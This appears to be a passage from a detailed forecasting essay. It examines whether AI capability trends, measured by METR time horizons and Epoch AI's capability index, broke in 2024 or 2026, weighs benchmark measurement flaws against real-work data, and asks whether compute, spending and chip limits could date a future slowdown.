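Squared errors are a sensible measure when every observation is about equally uncertain, but METR's estimates in minutes are not. Its original interval for the first GPT-4 ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411. The second is more than 40 times as wide, although both run from about half the estimate to about double it. Because the uncertainty is roughly constant in logarithms, the logarithmic fit is the better choice. A slight flattening in raw minutes among the last few models is well within their noise.

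Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because METR had not tried to minimise this error, and that they had tested every curve on the same data used to fit it. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile existing forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous one. In their conclusion, they were less cautious and described the growth as not exponential but "plateauing or possibly linear".

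Their two-part model, which separates base ability from reasoning, does not have the same weighting problem, because they fitted it to the models' success rates on individual tasks. The estimated turning point was November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened.

### What later models showed

The first measurement above the logistic curve's ceiling was already public when the paper appeared. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. But the confidence interval began at 110 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the curve.

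METR published its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, 11 days after the date on the paper. Lee notes that this was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was five hours. The revised tasks had raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, and raising the curve's ceiling by the same proportion would put it at five or six hours, so the curve could still barely fit this result. In May, METR estimated roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy, but three successive results so far above the ceiling are hard to attribute to noise.

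The two-part model has done little better. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025, as in METR's trend, they would have reached about five hours in July 2026. The two-part model's forecast was still close to that in July, but models had passed five hours months earlier. Measurements of time horizons this long are too unreliable to show clearly whether growth flattened after July, but the ECI kept rising.

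Like the logistic curve, METR's long-run exponential was too low for the models of 2026, so the logistic curve's failure does not show that every extrapolation is reliable. Ge and colleagues were right that two reasonable-looking fits to the same 15 models could give opposite answers. Choosing between them required an argument based on measurement error rather than the shape of the curve.

### Whether public data show a second break

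In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on the ECI, beating the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 168, and Epoch AI had calculated a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. The new record was therefore about five months ahead of the trend line, at the upper edge of the range expected if the trend had not changed. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra matches the record.

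Ten weeks earlier, at the start of September, the best score was 162.5, almost three points below the line and close to the lower edge of the interval. No public model had set a record since June. Someone checking the index might therefore have suspected a slowdown in September and an acceleration in November.

A test for a break is sharper when other evidence suggests the date. METR's investigation at Anthropic found an acceleration there since October 2025. In Epoch AI's data, record-setting reasoning models gained 12.7 points a year up to that month and 17.3 points a year from then until June 2026. The difference is a little under two standard errors, so the public data available in September did not establish a second break.

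The two record scores from autumn 2026 raise the later slope to about 20 points a year, more than three standard errors above the earlier slope. A difference that large would normally count as a break, but this one depends on only two models. Epoch AI also re-estimates all scores as new results arrive, so the November scores and the September trend line are not on quite the same scale. The score for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 154.0 in an earlier analysis to 153.1 in September.

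A one-time jump in capability would explain the public scores about as well as a faster pace of progress. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress, but rejects that explanation because of models that Anthropic has not released. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that, with those models included, progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Public scores from the first half of 2027 should show whether released models are also improving faster.

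### The date of the 2024 break and the wait for confirmation

The evidence for a break in 2024 is much stronger. Whether or not the fit includes GPT-4, reasoning models' scores start almost five points above the old ECI trend line and then rise faster than earlier models' scores did. METR's longer series also steepens, and models released since then have stayed far above its old trend.

The date of the acceleration is less certain. Allowing one breakpoint in the trend, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on the ECI, but a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues also found a breakpoint in spring 2024. The two lines in Epoch AI's September update, if extended, cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

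These dates are consistent with two accounts. The first is that the trend held until September 2024, when reasoning models brought both a jump and a steeper slope. The earlier dates would then result from fitting a single bend to data that contain a jump. The second is that progress had already sped up in early 2024. The non-reasoning models released from February onwards support this account, since they gained almost 11 points a year. The ECI has only one record-setting model in 2023, which is too few to tell which account is right, so the break can be dated to 2024 but not reliably to a month.

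Researchers noticed the change well before they could confirm it. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues observed that models since 2024 seemed to follow a faster trend. Epoch AI still wrote of a "potential acceleration" near April 2024 in its impact report for 2025. It found strong evidence of the change on three measures in April 2026, 19 months after the first reasoning model and two years after the date it had earlier estimated for the break. This delay is about what the statistics would predict. The detection lag calculated earlier for a change of 7 points a year, slightly smaller than the 8 observed here, was 11 to 22 months, depending on the certainty required and the correlation between errors.

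By April 2026, the old trend, extrapolated from non-reasoning models, gave an ECI of 143, while the new trend was at 160. A forecaster who waited for that certainty and kept to the old trend until the study appeared would have been 17 points too low, equivalent to more than two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

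## Measurement studies: did the trend change, or the yardstick?

The case for a break in 2024 depends on test scores, so a fault in the tests could have produced the apparent break. The statistical methods described so far treat each score as capability plus random error. But a scale can also be uneven, like a ruler with some marks closer together than others, and collecting more scores does not correct the unevenness.

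METR's scale is exposed to this problem because it converts ability into human working time:

growth of the time horizon = growth of ability / extra difficulty per doubling of task length,

with the time horizon's growth counted in doublings per month. Where tasks get much longer without getting much harder for AI, the divisor is small. The time horizon then shoots up, although the models are improving no faster than before.

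Other measurement errors can also distort a trend. If a test has too few hard tasks, all strong models score near the top, which hides any acceleration. Adding tasks that happen to suit newer models makes the trend steeper. Overestimating how long the longest tasks take people also makes it steeper, because only the newest models can complete those tasks.

The hardest fault to remove comes from training. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that any task a computer can grade can also be used to train a model. A test designer would need tasks more realistic than the developers' training material to avoid overstating real-world ability. The accelerations Epoch AI found were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this concern is greatest.

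### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, checked how evenly METR's scale is spaced. They took the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and fitted

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t).

Here p is a model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line, so that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces, and allowed it to rise at different rates but never fall.

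The fitted curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. To check that they were not just fitting noise, the researchers repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and used the rest to predict the results on them. Both curved models beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era.

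The formula shows why equal multiples of the time horizon can require unequal progress. A model has a time horizon of h when α = β · f(log₂ h), so moving from h₁ to h₂ requires α to rise by

β · (f(log₂ h₂) − f(log₂ h₁)).

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch and a fifth of a unit inside it. Going from 3 minutes to 30, inside the flat stretch, takes 3.3 doublings and requires 0.7 units of ability. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, outside it, takes the same number of doublings but requires 3.3 units. A developer whose models gained one unit every seven months would need less than five months for the first rise and 23 for the second. A chart of time horizons would show a level jump, with a steep climb followed by a return to the old slope.

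### Could the flat stretch explain the speed-up of 2024?

Models crossed the flat stretch at a suspicious time. METR supplies the estimates below, except that Lee gives the one for o1.

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, updated | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 to 6 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
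| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |

One could infer that Nguyen and Fithian's curve explains the acceleration, though they neither claim this nor dispute the exponential growth. A simple calculation gives the inference some appeal. From the updated GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 6.5 times, or once every 116 days. Counting only growth above 30 minutes leaves 3.4 doublings over the same period, or one every 219 days. That is almost exactly the pace from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the acceleration seems to disappear.

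The later models' results contradict this explanation. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came after the flat stretch, to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled every 113 days. After a level jump, the doubling time would have returned to about 220 days. Discounting the flat stretch therefore moves the break to around the end of 2024 but does not remove it.

A more technical objection also comes from the same study. METR's method forces a straight line through the flat stretch and estimates each time horizon from a model's results on tasks of every length. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability and laid them over METR's published time horizons, the two series almost coincided, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Because the values range from seconds to hours, this R² implies that the two series typically differ by about a quarter of a doubling, while the flat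 stretch spans almost four doublings. METR's chart is therefore closer to a chart of ability than to one of true time horizons, and most of a speed-up in it would be a speed-up in ability.

The flat stretch probably explains little of METR's measured acceleration. It matters more for anyone who takes the units literally, because the step from 4-minute to 15-minute tasks was small.

Switching from time horizons to ability scores does not fully settle whether progress has accelerated. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), argues that a claim of acceleration needs a scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as with degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI has this property. The example with the flat stretch supports Lewis, because the same steady progress is a straight line on one scale and a bent one on the other. But a forecaster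 does not need such a scale to predict the date of a particular milestone. If the milestone is itself a time horizon, the forecaster needs time horizons to keep growing at a predictable rate, even if nobody can say how much better each doubling makes a model.

### New tasks and guessed times

METR replaced its first set of tasks with version 1.1 in January 2026. METR says it added 73 tasks, and that it removed 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing or models could pass it by cheating. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

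The change from the first suite to version 1.1 made recent progress look faster. On the first suite, GPT-4 from November 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025 had time horizons of 8.5 and 138 minutes, a doubling every 159 days. On version 1.1, the same two models had time horizons of 3.6 and 214 minutes, a doubling every 109 days. This pair is an extreme case, and the doubling time for all models since 2023 changed much less. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It also moved to new testing software, which accounts for a small share of the changes in time horizon.

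METR retested only 14 of its 33 models, none from before 2023. Its long-run trend therefore combines old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new measurements of later models, and mixing the two can itself create a bend in the trend. This cannot explain the whole acceleration, though, because on the first suite the trend since 2024 was already much steeper than the long-run trend.

The human completion times are another weak point. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that a consistent error in these estimates would distort the acceleration measured in 2025. If the time horizon had grown at the long-run pace from 60 minutes in February 2025, it would have reached 3.4 hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, but METR estimated 12 hours. By this rough calculation, the model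 would be on the old trend only if the long tasks took people less than a third of the time METR assumed.

The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of uncertain human times more systematically in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and tasks that no person had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less stable. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The trend is more robust than any single point on it because a uniform error shifts the whole line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, it would have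 understated the length of the hardest tasks, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

### When the hard tasks run out

When a test lacks hard tasks, an ordinary score stops at 100%, but a time horizon can keep rising because METR extends a fitted curve beyond its longest tasks. The curve's shape shows how fragile this extrapolation is. Raising a model's success rate from 50% to 80%, or from even odds to 4 to 1, requires tasks about a quarter as long, so the odds of success roughly halve each time task length doubles. A model's 50% time horizon is therefore roughly the length of a task multiplied by the model's odds of succeeding at it.

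Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours and there are ten of them. A model that solves five has a time horizon of 16 hours, one that solves six has a horizon of 24 hours, and one that solves eight has a horizon of 64 hours, so three more successes would look like two doublings. The real estimate also uses shorter tasks, but strong models solve most of them, so the shorter tasks do little to set an upper limit on the estimate.

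Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly reached this point. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that it solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's data that were longer than eight hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR on its latest results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of recent months was real or a statistical artefact. METR then estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

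This kind of noise delays the detection of a break. Measured in doublings, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is almost 1.8 times as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.5. By the earlier lag formula, that much more noise would make a change of slope take nearly 50% longer to detect. The true effect is probably smaller, because METR gives every model the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks shifts the estimates for neighbouring models in the same direction. Even so, METR's chart became least reliable in the months when forecasters most wanted to know whether progress was speeding up again.

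### The longer tasks of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's answer to this problem on 20 November 2026. They added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

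That rate means a doubling time of about 110 days, between METR's earlier estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The longer tasks therefore support the faster trend and give no sign of a further acceleration. The level also fits reasonably well. An increase from 12 hours in February to about 40 in the autumn is 1.7 doublings, or one every four to five months. This is a little slower than the trend, but the February figure is far too noisy for the difference to be meaningful.

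With the new tasks, it is again unclear whether difficulty rises evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian had warned that the roughly straight relation between the two might not continue beyond the first suite's limit of about 30 hours. If difficulty rose slowly across another stretch of the scale, among week-long tasks, progress would again appear to speed up. If it rose steeply, progress would appear to stall.

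METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said the results did not surprise him. The results show that models are weak at such work now, but finding out whether they are improving at it more slowly will require the same tests on later models.

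### Benchmarks against work inside the companies

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, partly because the tasks are so unrealistic. METR itself lists many ways the tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task in the original suite, none involves working with others, and few penalize mistakes. METR also says that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer who does not know the project, and that an experienced team member would be quicker.

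Developers have begun to publish figures on how agents perform in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A November sequel with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finished tasks on their own. From March to October, that rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

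The technology writer Ramez Naam used such data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that AI at OpenAI can complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability, after adjusting upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. Extrapolating METR's trend using the ECI gives figures 33 times as high for OpenAI and 41 times as high for Google. Naam also finds that the 80% time horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Google's data cover only one period, so they cannot show a growth rate.

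OpenAI's four success rates are enough for a rough check. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success, as on METR's curve. In October, it reduced them by only 37%. The following estimates use 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges and extend the curve to other success rates.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
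| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The slope in real work therefore depends on the reliability required. At 35% it nearly matches METR's 3.6 months, and at 50% it is somewhat slower. At 80% there is hardly any growth, as Naam found. The last row is the least certain because it extrapolates a line through two points to tasks a tenth as long. It also conflicts with METR's benchmark, on which 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates. But those two rates come from one fitted curve, so they are not fully independent evidence.

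One likely cause is that many real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to satisfy, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and better models add little. Success rates also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

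OpenAI's figures may also understate progress. Researchers gave agents more ambitious work as the year went on, so a four-hour task in October was probably harder in other ways than a four-hour task in March.

The disagreement about level is much clearer. METR's time horizon of a work week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's success rates imply at 50% reliability. Part of the gap comes from the units, since METR counts the hours that people new to a project would take. Naam mentions estimates that an expert may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's hours are those of experts, a tenfold difference in speed could reduce the gap to about a factor of two, but a smaller difference would leave much more of it unexplained. Kwa's note for METR reports an even larger gap between kinds of work, with time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. But METR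 found similar exponential trends across such fields.

If AI's time horizon on real work is 18 times shorter than on the benchmark but grows at the same pace, a milestone arrives 4.2 doublings later, or 15 months at METR's latest rate. If a job needs 80% reliability and the slower slope is right, the gap keeps widening and the benchmark trend gives no useful date. Witkin's objection is strongest for these jobs. For work that people can easily check and hand back when it fails, the rough agreement in slope is evidence against the claim that the benchmark is uninformative.

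None of this evidence can test whether the 2024 break also occurred outside the benchmarks. OpenAI's success rates begin in January 2026, more than a year after the first reasoning model, so they can't be used to compare the pace of progress before and after the break.

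## Compute and other inputs: can known limits date a break in advance?

Inputs could reveal a coming break in the trend before capability scores do. Companies order chips and plan data centres years before they use them, and forecasters can already estimate how much money and electricity the world has available.

### This decade or slower

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first well-known version of the argument from limited inputs in June 2024, in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), he means AI that could do all the work of an AI researcher. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI would take, and Aschenbrenner argues that forecasters should spread this uncertainty over factors of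 ten in effective compute, not over calendar years. Moore's law at its best brought 1 to 1.5 factors of ten in a decade. He expected more than ten such factors in the 2020s and a "slow slog" after the early 2030s.

Suppose, for illustration, that each further tenfold increase in compute has a 5% chance of being enough for AGI. Ten such increases in a decade would give a 40% chance of AGI, while a decade of growth at the pace of Moore's law would give about 6%. On this view, AGI will most likely arrive while compute is growing fast, and if it doesn't, it may be a long way off.

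Aschenbrenner expects the slowdown because developers can make this decade's gains only once. Their spending has been rising from a million dollars per model towards $100 billion to $1 trillion per cluster, which he thinks is about the most big companies could afford. After that, budgets could grow only with the economy, at about 2% a year. Chip designers gained speed by specialising chips for AI, and by 2030 they will have little left to specialise. Algorithms should also improve more slowly once most of the talented people work on AI, though he calls this the hardest part to predict.

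When spending grows quickly, even a rough estimate of its limit helps date a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and the largest cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70% a year. At that pace, AI spending would reach 10% of today's world output in a little over four years and all of it in less than nine. Ceilings of 2% and 10% of world output differ by a factor of five, but spending would reach them only three years apart.

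According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, because training budgets grow 3.5-fold and a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. By the same arithmetic, if budgets grew by only 2% a year, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from 5 months to 20.

Capability growth would slow as much as compute growth only if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms supplied roughly 0.3 of the 0.55 units of capability gained each year. On that estimate, if compute growth slowed by three quarters and algorithms kept their pace, capability growth would slow by only about a third.

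Epoch AI bases its version of the argument on OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI compute, which was perhaps 15–20% at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's, and for it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. Epoch AI doesn't expect a "wall" at that point, because companies would keep adding chips even if their budgets stayed flat.

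### The compute trend of 2018

Forecasters have already seen one break in the compute trend. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold by the time of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with 18 doublings.

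OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but said it could not predict from past trends how long it would last. It named cost as an eventual but distant limit, since the largest runs used a few million dollars' worth of hardware and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But if compute doubled every 3.4 months, hardware spending on the largest run would grow from $5 million to $1 trillion in five years, or about six if chips got 50% better per dollar each year. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

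The "AI and Compute" trend ended around the time OpenAI published it, although the limit on hardware spending would have allowed it to continue until 2023 or 2024. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling of compute between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. Returning to the trend would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion. Lyzhov's correction came almost three years after OpenAI published the trend.

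Analysts then disagreed about whether there had been a break. Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute*, collected 93 models from 2012 to 2022 and found that compute doubled every 5.7 months. Splitting the data at the end of 2017 gave doubling times of 3.7 months before and 4.5 after, with intervals that overlap almost completely. In their preferred interpretation, compute for ordinary models had doubled at nearly the same rate throughout, while a few projects with far larger budgets had formed a separate trend in late 2015, and OpenAI had fitted one line to both groups. A reader replied that AlphaGo Master had used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were near the end of OpenAI's series, where they had the most influence on the slope.

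While the record for compute barely moved, language models, which had started far below it, were catching up, and METR's time horizon grew quickly between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. A forecaster who had immediately noticed the break in compute and predicted a slowdown in capability would have been wrong.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Spending could slow well before it reaches a ceiling. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Each step takes longer than the last because larger projects require things that take longer to build.

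| What a developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

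Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. They estimated that OpenAI had $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold each year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, they put the date around 2035.

A simple version of the model shows where the five years come from. Suppose the pace of growth falls in proportion as the lead time rises. At 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years, so x further tenfold increases take

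2.9 · (x + a·x² / 2L) years,

where L is the lead time at the start and a is the number of years that each tenfold increase adds. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases. With a and L both equal to one year, the formula gives ten years from mid-2025, close to the published date. If the lead time at the start was already two years, the date is 2033. If each tenfold increase adds only four months, which Edelman and Ho consider possible, it is 2032.

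They also give reasons for doubt. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and investors may not wait for results. Events since then have mostly supported these doubts. Edelman and Ho wrote that Meta expected its Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but by November 2026 Epoch AI expected it to have computing power equivalent to 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The model may still prove right about the 2030s, when developers would need new chip factories, but the slowdown it predicted "soon" has not appeared in OpenAI's budget.

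### From a compute slowdown to later milestones

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a two-part model to work out how slower compute growth would affect METR's trend. In the model, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is experiment compute and A is algorithmic efficiency.

1. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, A·C. A 1% increase in effective compute raises it by γ%.
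2. Experiments produce better algorithms, but ideas get harder to find. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E, where λ measures the returns to experiments and β how quickly ideas get harder.

Together these give

growth of Y = γ · (growth of C + (λ/β) · growth of E).

If training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen a doubling time of seven months to 14 months.

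The model works only if γ stays constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share the same algorithms. A single slope of about 0.45 fitted well, which means the time horizon nearly tripled with each tenfold increase in compute. The relation flattened somewhat for the largest models.

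They then applied OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which keeps to the old pace until about 2028 and slows after that. Under that projection, AI reaches 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability on them seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for the stricter milestone because more of its remaining doublings fall in the slow period. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays grow, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

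All these delays assume that compute alone limits research. The model's equation for algorithms includes neither human nor AI researchers, so it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems build ever better successors on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the model applies only until such a process begins. Adding human researchers made little difference, as halving compute growth then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

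The assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute growth matters even without a singularity. If compute growth halved and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to 14. If algorithms instead kept improving at their estimated rate of about 3.5-fold a year, it would lengthen to about nine and a half months. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models cannot test this assumption, because it measures the effect of training compute and not how experiments affect algorithmic progress.

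The historical evidence for proportionality is also weak. Any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years are proportional on a logarithmic scale, whether or not one drives the other. Checking whether they speed up or slow down together is a better test. The time horizon has grown faster since 2024, but training compute shows no matching change, and METR found that faster compute scaling did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Something other than compute can therefore speed up growth in the time horizon, and it might also sustain that growth when compute growth slows.

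### Capital spending and cash flow

Listed companies publish their capital spending every quarter, so outsiders can see it better than any other input. It is also steady enough that a break would show within a few quarters. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion.

Epoch AI fitted trends for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from 2023 to early 2026. Capital spending grew 70% a year and cash from operations 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026, and it did so at about that time. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year and took in $542.9 billion.

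Forecasters had dated this crossing in advance, but spending continued because companies can borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes almost $50 billion of debt raised for chips and data centres that Anthropic will use. Suppliers guaranteed much of it, but lenders also provided $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the next constraint. Interest on such unguaranteed loans would probably rise sharply before any cut in spending.

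Changes in spending can also mislead. Microsoft spent about $45 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion. 王 (2026) attributes the shortfall to late deliveries, not to a cutback, in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the quarter's results. 许 explains in *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念* that Amazon raised its 2026 budget by $20 billion mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, so the extra money may not buy more compute.

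A reasonable sign of a break would be spending growth below 30% for three quarters in a row, after adjusting for chip and memory prices. Companies' cash from operations grew 29% in the first nine months of 2026, so below that threshold their spending would be growing no faster than about the rate of their cash from operations. Published forecasts for 2027 fall on both sides of 30%. The Wall Street estimates that 许 cites for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta imply growth of about 20%, while the industry forecast of $1.3 trillion in 王 implies nearly 80%.

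How much warning this gives depends on what the money buys. Servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a large data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and companies can put them to use within months. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, and companies sign contracts even earlier. *美股财报季后的思考* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, puts new commitments by Google, Meta and Microsoft at almost $900 billion in a single quarter. These commitments will keep the companies spending for years even if they change their plans.

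Compute would also keep growing for a while after spending stopped growing entirely. If the world's stock of AI compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the stock would still grow 2.1-fold in the first year of flat spending and 1.8-fold in the second, provided few old chips wore out.

### Chips and memory

Chip sales are closer to usable compute, and Epoch AI can estimate them fairly well from company reports. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Progress in capability sped up in 2024 despite this large slowdown in an important input.

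Chips usually go into use one or two quarters after they are sold, so shipments give little warning of a break. Orders for factory equipment give more, since the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive and a new factory takes four or five years. Memory may run short first. It makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

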